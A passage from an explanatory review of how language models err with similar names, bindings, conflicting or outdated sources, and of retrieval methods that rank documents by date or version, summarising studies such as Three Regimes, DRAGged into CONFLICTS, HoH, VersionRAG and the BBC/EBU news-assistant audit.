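The drug's full name raises the probability by 0.8 compared with a nonsense word. The ending alone raises it by 0.6, or 75% of the increase, and the beginning alone by 0.1, or 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% appears only when both parts are present, which suggests knowledge of the specific drug.

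The researchers applied this to 653 real drugs. When Qwen2.5-7B chose a drug's definition from a list, it relied mainly on the name's ending for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157. For another 250, it didn't reliably distinguish the name from nonsense. When asked whether a drug treats a condition, it relied on the ending for 110 drugs and on the whole name for 187.

Inferring a drug's class from the ending of its name is often sensible, but it becomes risky when the model adds facts specific to one member of the class. OLMo-3-7B, for example, attributed the mechanisms of naphazoline to the eye-allergy drug antazoline, a different drug with a similar name. The models also rarely mentioned this shortcut in their explanations. Qwen2.5-7B chose the class implied by the ending for 41 of 70 invented names but mentioned the ending in only 8 of those 41 explanations.

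To find where this happens inside the model, the researchers copied internal states from a run where the drug's name had a real ending into a run with a nonsense name. Copying the state at the end of the drug's name had the strongest effect in roughly layers 2 to 10. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

### How models keep track of who has what

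Some mix-ups happen even when the prompt states every fact the model needs. To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model has to link Ann to pie and then find that link again. Researchers call this *binding*. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models retrieve such links by position in the list, by the name in the question, and by a direct pointer to the answer.

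They separated the three by copying the model's internal state from one prompt into another:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The model normally answers the first prompt with tea. Copying in the state from the second prompt changes the answer to jam if that state carries the position of the right pair (second), to ale if it carries the name Ann, and to pie if it carries a pointer to pie.

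In lists of 20 pairs, the position signal worked well near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour and spread to neighbouring pairs. The other two routes were more exact and often made up for this. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler to prompts for a 2-billion-parameter model, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair. These experiments explain how a model could take a fact from the next entry in a list, but they don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

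A model can answer wrongly even when its internal state contains the right link. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 small open models eight random pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one pair. They trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to read the right answer from the model's internal state. In the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, the probe found the right answer in about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight.

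Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers then pushed the model's internal state towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models, which is evidence that the information was usable, but it also made between 3% and 36% of previously correct answers wrong. In a separate test with fixed settings, the method corrected less than a fifth of the errors in four other small models.

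### One mechanism or several?

Overshadowing and the drug-name shortcut probably have the same cause. In both, training links the shared part of the wording to one answer, and the part that should change the answer has too little influence. The ending "-cillin" is the shared part, like "Happy", and the rest of the drug's name should change the answer, like "Groundhog". OLMo-3-7B relied more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training data, which fits this account. But the correlation was weak (−0.21) and appeared when the model chose definitions but not when it answered open-ended questions.

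Binding errors need a different explanation. The pairs in *Legible Failures* were random and new in every trial, so training couldn't have taught the models to prefer a particular wrong partner. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, the position signal strayed to nearby pairs in the list, regardless of their meaning.

Semantic leakage is harder to classify. Gonen and colleagues link it to overshadowing because both involve strong learned associations, but leakage gives an irrelevant word too much influence, whereas overshadowing gives a decisive word too little. Faulty binding is also an unlikely cause. If a model had confused Henry with Michael, it should leak no more than it does when Michael himself likes koalas, yet four models leaked more.

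None of these studies traced two of the effects inside the same model, so the effects may still share some internal mechanisms. The difference between them affects what a search step can fix. Documents can correct a misleading association from training, as the scientists' profiles did. They help less with binding, because the model still has to match each fact to the person or thing it describes. The models that merged the three Judge Days, for example, already had a titled passage about each one.

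## What does a model do when its sources disagree?

A near-miss source often gives a different answer than the right source does, such as another year's wage or another judge's birthplace. The model may also have learned a third answer in training. It can choose one answer, report several, or merge them into one that no source supports. The right response depends on why the sources disagree. If one of two birth dates is a mistake, the answer should leave it out. If the dates belong to two people with the same name, the answer should give both and say whose they are.

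### Three kinds of conflict

Researchers usually divide knowledge conflicts by where the two sides come from:

- **Context against memory:** the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by stating that the capital of Poland is London.
- **Document against document:** two retrieved texts contradict each other, for example about when a television series came out.
- **Memory against itself:** the training data contained inconsistent versions of a fact, so the model may give different answers when the question is reworded.

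Conflicts within a model's own memory are hard to observe because nothing in the prompt reveals them. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) describes how her group tried to study them by comparing facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint. Altered documents shifted the models' answers more easily for facts that never change, although one might expect documents to have the most influence where memory is already inconsistent. This is a problem for search systems, because changing facts are the ones that most need a current document.

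### Swapped names and false accounts

To study context against memory, researchers need documents that contradict the model's training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made them by *entity swapping*. They took passages from which a model had answered correctly and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. In one passage, the United States now declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. A model that still answers "Germany" is relying on memory. Their measure is the *memorization ratio*:

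M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of responses with the original answer, and p_s is the share with the substitute. If a model gives the original in 20% of cases, the substitute in 50% and something else in 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio leaves out the last group, which was often large. In those cases the conflict led the model to an answer that matched neither source.

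Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, replaced the swap with a coherent false account, which they call *counter-memory*:

1. Ask the model a question without documents, and record its answer and the background it gives in support.
2. Choose a different answer, and have ChatGPT write a passage that supports it.
3. Use a separate classifier to check that each passage supports its answer.
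4. Show the model its own background text, and drop the question if its answer changes.

One of the resulting passages describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, complete with a royal palace.

The two studies reached opposite conclusions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept to memory in about 47% of answers in the first study and followed the document in about 96% in the second. The first rate varied widely with the training dataset. Longpre and colleagues report that models trained on one dataset gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, while models trained on another did so up to 75% of the time.

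The studies also used different models, so comparing results within the second study is more useful. When Xie and colleagues tried entity swaps, the models they tested mostly answered from memory as well, probably because a swapped passage still contains clues to the original answer. For example, when given the text "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C.

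A model's answer also depends on the other passages in the prompt. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it, the models tended to choose the one that agreed. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models relied less on memory as more passages contained the swapped name.

### An attempt to reconcile the results

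Jeripity Venkata argues that these studies put models in different situations, or regimes, and that a different factor matters most in each:

| Situation | Main factor |
|---|---|
| The model sees a document, and nothing brings up its own answer | How coherent and assertive the document is |
| The model's own answer and the document are both in play | How well the model knows the fact |
| The instructions determine which source to use | What the task requires |

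He tested this on five models with 450 questions, mostly about creative works. He divided the questions into three groups by how many Wikipedia page views their subjects receive. Each question came with one false sentence that named a random substitute. The table shows how often the models followed that sentence. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Same, obscure subjects | Same, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
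|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document every time. Once a model had given its own answer, it was less likely to abandon that answer when the subject was famous. For Claude, a tenfold increase in the subject's page views reduced the odds of following the false sentence by about 60%. About a quarter of DeepSeek's responses in this condition matched neither answer.

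The experiment supports the broad idea that the situation matters, but leaves several specific claims open. It doesn't test coherence, because every false statement was a single sentence. The models followed these sentences about as often as Xie and colleagues' models followed full passages, so a well-written account doesn't seem to be necessary.

Many of the conflicts may also have been weak. Without a document, the models answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly. If a model can't name the director of an obscure film on its own, it is reasonable for it to accept the document's answer.

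The drop after a model gives its own answer could also come from the prompt's wording. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the prompt gave the model's earlier answer after the words "You said", and 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the conversation's structure, but the second version also included a notice that a new source disagreed, which could have made the model more careful.

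He calls the task instruction the most powerful variable in the study. That holds for four of the models, but not for DeepSeek. Changing the instruction shifted DeepSeek's rate by 29 points, while having it give its own answer first lowered the rate by 43.

### How much depends on the task?

The idea that the task determines the right source comes from an earlier study, *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). It uses five tasks built from the same facts: copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, give both the passage's answer and the remembered one, and answer from two contradictory passages.

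Each passage agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model had learned that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one would be that a dance party did.

Conflict barely affected copying, but it lowered scores on the tasks that required knowledge. These are GPT-5.2's results when the prompt told it to answer from memory alone:

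| Passage in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 71.8% |

*Three Regimes* attributes the 55.5-point drop to a mismatch between task and context. But the implausible passages created the same mismatch and led to a drop of only 17.4 points. Much of the larger drop therefore depended on how believable the passage was.

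The two studies also had different results on how well instructions work. GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, while GPT-5.2 failed on about two-thirds of the questions with a plausible passage. The studies used different tests as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and some of his random substitutes were easy to reject. For example, one false sentence named John Farrow as a director of the series *Breaking Bad*, which began decades after his death. The results also differ when models are told to use only the document. His five models did so every time, but GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on this task with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. Instructions therefore seem less reliable with realistic passages than his results suggest.

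The 33.7% doesn't measure whether the model's answers were true. Sun and colleagues chose questions with at least two acceptable answers and treated the one the model consistently preferred as its memory. The plausible passages supported another acceptable answer, so a model that switched had disobeyed the instruction to ignore the passage but had not necessarily said anything false.

The six models were supposed to report both answers when given two contradictory passages. They scored between 41.2% and 60.9% when the contradiction was plausible, and all six did better when it was implausible. When Sun and colleagues repeated a passage, the remaining errors favoured the answer that appeared more often. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) likewise found that models side with the majority of documents and prefer evidence that matches their memory.

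### Small changes with large effects

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open-weight models with prompts that make a false claim, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask about it. The main test used 47,299 such prompts covering 218 countries.

They also ran the comparison that *Three Regimes* lacks, replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The passage made the false answer more probable in every model, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

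Some of that increase could come from the passage's length. When the researchers put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one Pythia model's rate of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. But the same kind of filler lowered the rate by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in Ministral models. Only the coherent passage raised the rate in every model, which is good evidence that coherence matters apart from length.

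Larger models generally answered from memory more often, partly because the smaller ones hadn't learned the answers. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the books' authors even when the prompt contained no false statement. Further training after the main run had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and the instruction-following versions of Ministral rely on it more.

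The results also make the boundary between the regimes less clear. 17 of these 31 models answered with the remembered capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, even though, according to *Three Regimes*, popularity should matter little when a model sees only a document. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. Changing it from a question-and-answer format to a sentence that begins "Of course" shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a preference for memory or context isn't a stable property of a model. So a percentage from one prompt, such as the 47% or the 96%, can't show how a model will behave in general.

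### Old and new functions in one program

A short answer can usually draw on only one source, but a program can use material from two. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) asked three small Llama 3 models to solve programming problems and noted which functions and operators each solution used. They then repeated the problem with a notice that one of these was deprecated, meaning programmers should no longer use it. Some notices also named a replacement function.

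All three models mostly kept to what they had already written. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models followed the notices more often than the 1-billion-parameter one. The pattern was the opposite on the same study's factual questions, where the larger models relied more on memory.

When the notice named a replacement, the 8-billion-parameter model was much more likely than the others to use both the old function and the new one. If the old function had been removed, such a program would usually fail, even though it also contained the correct update. Among programs that followed the notice, a smaller share worked when the notice named a replacement than when it gave only the deprecation.

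The notices were invented, which makes the models' resistance look worse than it is. For example, the notices they ignored most often were about Python dropping a basic operator, which is very unlikely to happen. The result is weak evidence of how models respond to a real change in a library's official documentation.

### Clinical trials of toasters

Resistance to false context can disappear when the context looks like scientific evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative on the basis of real clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports with one of four kinds of substitute:

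- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for something else
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas

The dataset, MedCounterFact, contained 809 items after three faulty ones were removed. For each item, the model could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

The nine models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments when they had no trial reports, but once they were given the reports, their answers were largely the same for both. A prompt that urged scepticism helped only slightly, and the average gap in "uncertain" answers between the substitutes and the real treatments was still below 13 points for every model. In up to 80% of responses about toxic substances, the reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong.

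Some models merged the two sources instead of choosing between them. One response gave a flat, possibly absorbable material as a possible meaning of "SIM card". Neither the trial reports nor the facts about SIM cards describe such a material. The model had combined the flat shape of a real SIM card with the medical setting.

Mo and colleagues also tracked how Qwen2.5-7B internally represented the word "toaster". They trained a probe to distinguish treatments from ordinary objects and applied it at each mention. After about six mentions in the altered trial reports, the probe classified the toaster as a treatment. This didn't happen when they inserted the word into random sentences from other trials, so the medical vocabulary alone doesn't explain the shift.

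These documents are entity swaps, and they contain plenty of clues that something is wrong, yet the models followed them. This is probably because, unlike with the earlier swaps, the models had no competing answer in memory. A model can fall back on "Washington, D.C." for the American capital, but it has learned no trial result for toasters. The questions also asked what the given studies show, so "higher" can be an accurate summary of the documents. The main failure is that the answers included no warning. When the researchers supplied warnings from a separate detector, the models' reasoning identified the problem more often, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

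### When search results contradict each other

Real search results disagree for more ordinary reasons. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google search results each. Annotators with linguistic training labelled the type of disagreement, and the researchers defined the right response for each type. The last two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, gave that response.

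| Type | Questions | Right response | Standard prompt | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary answers | 115 | Combine them without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Report both sides neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated or false source | 62 outdated, 5 false | Give the current or reliable answer | 74.2% | 80.3% |

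The researchers examined 40 of this model's failures by hand. The model tended to give only one viewpoint, or lean heavily towards one, when it should have reported several. It also often hedged between several answers when only one was right.

Merging can produce an error even if every sentence has a source. For a question about when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one search result correctly gave the premiere date as April 4, 2017, and another wrongly gave the release date as May 30, when the last episode aired. One response treated these as two separate events, stating that the season premiered on April 4 and "was released" on May 30, with a citation for each.

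Checking citations alone would not show whether a model handled a disagreement correctly. Across all the models, 90% to 99% of sentences had support in the search results under the standard prompt, but only 59% to 68% of responses handled the disagreement correctly. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human judges in 89% of a sample of 100. Such graders can also make mistakes when sources conflict with their training. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong because it contradicted what the model had learned in training, even though the answer matched the supplied passage.

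Telling models the correct type of conflict improved their handling of it by 24 points on average. When models were asked to identify the type first, the gain was only 9 points, because they were right 53% to 65% of the time. The type can be hard to identify from a short extract. Search snippets for a question about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles made clear that these dates referred to different events in the company's history.

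The mix of types doesn't show how common conflicts are, because Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce them. Even so, annotators found only five cases of misinformation. Augenstein reports that conflicts between documents and a model's memory are rare in the text that search systems retrieve, and that artificial datasets make them seem more important than they are.

### Namesakes and false documents together

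A model may have to report several answers from one set of documents and reject others. *RAMDocs* tests this with 500 questions about namesakes. Wang and colleagues built it from AmbigDocs, whose questions they had also run on later models. On average, each question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, about 1.7 of which are false or irrelevant.

One question asks for Michael Jordan's year of birth. The documents give 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor and, in a false document, 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes both valid years and leaves out 1998. To reject that year, the model has to work out that the false document is about the basketball player, since it could otherwise be a correct document about a third Michael Jordan.

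With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%. All three had scored at least 41% on namesakes alone. In a separate test with one document for each of two valid answers, Llama's accuracy fell by 46% as the researchers raised the number of false documents to three.

Giving each document to a separate copy of the model, which had helped on the AmbigDocs questions, raised the scores to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%. The copies received a summary of all the replies and could then revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The gains are smaller than on namesakes alone, where the method had to keep answers apart but didn't have to decide which documents to believe.

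## Why do systems answer from outdated documents?

Two documents can also disagree because a rule changed after the older one was written. Suppose a shop's returns policy gave customers 30 days, and a new version raised the limit to 60 days on January 1, 2026. The shop's document collection contains both versions. On March 2, 2026, a customer asks, "How long do I have to return a jacket?"

Suppose the old and new versions of a document have nearly the same wording. A question that contains no date will match both almost equally well. The cosine similarity might be 0.86 for the old version and 0.85 for the new one, which has an extra sentence about gifts, so the old version ranks first. If the search returns both, the model has to work out which one applies, and chunking may have removed the dates. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses a change from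 30 to 60 days to show why similarity alone can't determine which version applies.

Using the customer's outdated policy is only one of four errors that involve time:

| Error | Question | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stale document | How long do I have? | 30 days, from the old policy |
| Wrong version | My contract refers to version 1. How long do I have? | 60 days, from version 2 |
| Past date, present fact | How long did customers have in June 2025? | 60 days |
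| Mixed dates | When does my time run out? | 60 days after purchase, although the new policy counts from delivery and only the old one counted from purchase |

Always choosing the newest document would fix the stale answer, but it would cause the errors about version 1 and June 2025.

### How much harm does an outdated passage do?

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of outdated information from monthly copies of Wikipedia. They compared each copy with the next month's, from June to November 2024, to find sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question for each changed fact, with the current answer and the outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, including old versions of the articles.

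The experiment tested three models on a sample of 10,000 questions. The prompt gave the current date and the date each document was last changed, and included an instruction to prefer the most current information. For every result in the table, the model received three passages. One contained the right answer, and the other two were either both distracting or one distracting and one outdated.

| Model | Right answers, no outdated passage | Right answers, one outdated | Wrong answers, no outdated passage | Wrong answers, one outdated |
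|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one lowered scores by 12 to 23 points, while raising the number of distracting passages from two to six lowered them by at most 2.5. Unlike many distracting passages, an outdated passage contains something that looks exactly like an answer.

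The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Llama-3.1-70B gave more right answers with the newest passage first (88.4%) than with it last (73.5%), while Qwen2.5-7B gave more with it last (63.9%) than first (41.4%). Sorting passages by date is therefore a safe fix only if the developer tests it on the model in use.

Ouyang and colleagues score models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so a model that always declined to answer would score zero. Qwen's score fell to −2.8% in the worst case. They describe this as worse than random guessing, which overstates the result.

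The outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they were nearly identical to the right ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated text on the web is more varied. The models are also from 2024, so the comparison between outdated and distracting passages is more useful than the exact rates.

### Adding time to the similarity score

One remedy is to rank passages by age as well as similarity. Xu's system, SmartVector, uses this formula:

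score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × time + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links

The time score is 2^(−age in days / 30), so it halves every 30 days. If the document has expired, the time score is fixed at 0.05. Confidence starts at a value that depends on the type of source, such as 0.90 for a policy document and 0.30 for a chat message. It also halves every 30 days, and it changes with use and feedback. The last part is higher for passages with many links to others.

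On March 2, the shop's new policy is 60 days old, so its time score is 2^(−2), or 0.25. These are the first two parts of the formula:

| Version | Similarity part | Time part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, expired | 0.35 × 0.86 = 0.301 | 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.013 | 0.314 |
| New, 60 days old | 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.298 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.063 | 0.360 |

The new version now ranks first. On a synthetic test with 258 passages and 138 questions, SmartVector cut the rate of stale answers from 35.0% to 13.3%. It put the right passage first for 62.0% of held-out questions, versus 31.0% for plain similarity. The test is small, and Xu describes the weights as defaults to tune for each collection.

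### Where a preference for recent documents backfires

The same formula fails if the shop doesn't change its policy again. After 130 days, the new version's time score drops below 0.05, the score of an expired document, even though the new version is still in force. After a year it is close to zero, and the old version ranks first again, by 0.314 to 0.298. SmartVector also marks replaced documents as deprecated, so a developer could avoid this problem by excluding them from the search.

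Ouyang and colleagues found a similar drawback in their own search engine. Without any preference for recent pages, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a right one for 87%. Penalizing older pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a right one to 70%, probably because recently edited pages on other subjects displaced some of the right ones.

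Questions about the past are a more basic problem. No half-life is right for both "How long do I have?" and "How long did customers have in June 2025?", because the old policy is correct only for the second. The system has to work out which date the question is about before it ranks documents.

### Finding the date in the question

Many questions depend on a date without stating it. *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoQA, which contains 5,176 questions in Chinese and was built from about 350,000 news texts published between January 2019 and August 2024. GPT-4o mini condensed the texts into 294,696 paragraphs of dated facts, and GPT-4o wrote questions from them. People reviewed about 6,000 samples, found more than 95% correct and removed the errors they identified.

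Only 2,000 of the questions have an explicit time expression, such as "in 2023". In the other 3,176, the time is implicit. One asks which Chinese player reached the Wimbledon mixed doubles final in July of last year. The answer depends on when someone asks, so each question in the dataset comes with a reference date. Another asks about something that happened on the opening day of the Beijing Winter Olympics, so the system first has to find that date in a different document. In all, 1,915 questions need more than one document, and models without a search step did much worse on these.

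A date filter can't help with an implicit question until something turns "last year" into a year. This limits the system that Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, published in November. Their system, TempoRAG, classifies each question before it ranks the passages:

1. A small classifier labels the question as current, historical or timeless.
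2. An embedding search fetches 80 candidates, and a reranker helps cut them to 40.
3. For a current question, the system keeps the passages that share the most words with the question and puts the newest first. For a historical question, it looks for passages about the right entity whose dates fall inside a window around the target date.
4. It checks whether the evidence looks sufficient, and can search again up to twice.

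The window's width depends on how precisely the question states the date. If the question names a year, such as 2016, the window starts at one year on either side. If no passage fits, it widens to 1.75 years, then 2.875, and finally 4. If the question names a decade, the window starts at five years.

TempoRAG also reads dates in the text of a passage, not just the date attached to the document. If a passage states that someone held office from 2014 to 2018, its distance from 2016 is zero, even if the passage was written in 2020. The time score for a historical question is:

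time score = max(0, 1 − distance / window)

With a window of one year, a passage six months away scores 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues compared TempoRAG with a simpler filter that always keeps passages within two years of the target date. On 77 questions written from templates, TempoRAG answered 73 correctly and the filter 72. On 193 questions about new entities, TempoRAG scored 76.2% and the filter 68.4%. On 500 questions from TimeQA, an older benchmark based on Wikipedia, TempoRAG found the answer for 29.6% and the filter for 27.0%, a gap that could be due to chance. A ranker that lowers a passage's score for each year it is from the target date reached 23.4%.

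The experiments support choosing a time period before ranking, but they don't show that the adjustable window is much better than a fixed one. Most of the gains came from filtering by entity and selecting the right sentence, steps the compared systems shared. The repeated searches added delay and didn't produce any more correct answers. TempoRAG also has no rule for phrases such as "last year", and it measures the age of current facts from October 1, 2025, more than a year before the paper appeared.

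### Searching within one version

Some questions are about a version rather than a date. In PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, a component called Transformer gained a setting named "bias" in version 2.1. If someone asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the right answer is that version 2.0 doesn't have the setting. But a plain search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages include the setting and so match the question better.

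Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, built a system that treats the version as a strict filter. It prepares the collection in five steps:

1. Read each document's title and version from its file name or header, or have a language model extract them.
2. Group the versions of the same document.
3. Put them in order in a graph, with links from each document to its versions and from each version to the next.
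4. Cut the text into chunks, and label every chunk with its document and version.
5. Record what changed between consecutive versions, using the published list of changes or a direct comparison of the two texts.

A language model first decides whether a question asks for content, a list of versions or a change. For content, the system searches only the chunks of the right version. For a change, it looks up the records from step 5. These records matter when no document states the change. For example, a feature may be missing from version 3.12 of a manual and present in 3.13, though neither text contains the sentence "added in 3.13".

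Xu quotes an accuracy of 90% for VersionRAG and 58% for plain RAG, which come from an earlier version of the paper. The revised paper has two new tests, one with 869 questions about software documentation and one with 547 about amended UK laws. These are the results with GPT-5.4 mini:

| System | Software | UK laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 40.5% | 24.5% |
| VersionRAG without change records | 87.4% | 70.4% |
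| Full VersionRAG | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Most of the improvement doesn't require a graph database. Stuhlmann and colleagues also tried a simple filter on the version labels, which scored 85.5% on software, compared with 86.1% for the graph without change records on the same index. For the returns policy, labeling each chunk with its version and filtering on that label would probably be enough to answer what version 1 allows. The change records mainly help with questions about when something changed.

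The system's advantage over plain RAG would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because four of the six question categories require reasoning about versions. The system also chose the wrong search route for 22% to 30% of questions about published changes. If some versions are missing from the collection, the system can only place a change between the versions it has. With 26% of versions left, it named the exact version in 19.6% of cases, although it found the right gap between the remaining versions in 85.0%.

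### Graphs of dated facts

A *temporal graph* attaches dates to individual facts instead of to whole documents. An ordinary knowledge graph stores a fact as two things and a relation between them, so a company's revenue for 2021 and 2022 becomes two figures with no years. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (Han, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) adds the date as a fourth part. Its system, TG-RAG, also builds a calendar of years, quarters, months and days, and links each fact to the period it belongs to.

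A language model identifies the period a question is about, such as the third quarter of 2022. The system then finds related facts, scores any outside that period as zero, and retrieves the chunks that the remaining facts came from. A summary for each period helps with broader questions about trends. When new documents arrive, the system updates only the affected periods.

Han and colleagues tested TG-RAG on 480 transcripts of company earnings calls from 2020 to 2024. Using documents up to 2023, TG-RAG got 59.9% of the answers' factual elements right, compared with 38.5% for plain RAG. The same model reached 90.2% when the correct evidence was in the prompt. Retrieval therefore accounted for much of the remaining error. After the team added the 2024 transcripts, TG-RAG's score on the older questions fell slightly, to 58.7%.

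These gains didn't carry over to versioned documents. In tests by Stuhlmann and colleagues, TG-RAG scored between 34.0% and 52.1% on software, depending on the model. TG-RAG rejected most version numbers as invalid dates, so its graph had 732 nodes for dates and only five for versions. Dates can't replace version numbers, since Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day. The rejected version numbers can't be the whole explanation, because TG-RAG averaged about 22% on UK laws, slightly below plain RAG, even though the versions of those laws do have dates. Stuhlmann and colleagues used TG-RAG's standard settings, so tuning might have helped.

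### Outdated answers in news assistants

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, looked for these errors in the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked each assistant 30 news questions in 14 languages and told it to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

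The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The study describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy issues but doesn't give a separate rate for it. If the journalists counted outdated information as an accuracy problem, at most 20% of answers were seriously outdated.

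Besides wrong sources, the 31% also includes answers without any sources and claims that the cited page didn't support. Gemini accounts for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the others. It often attributed claims to a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster. The instruction to use the broadcaster's material may have encouraged this, so the rate could be lower for ordinary questions.

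Some errors came from old documents. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article when it stated that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Other errors probably came from training data. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot also gave the date of his death, so its answer mixed information from before and after he died. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account, especially for developing stories.

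The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so the smaller drop in accuracy problems could be chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, which makes the comparison less exact.

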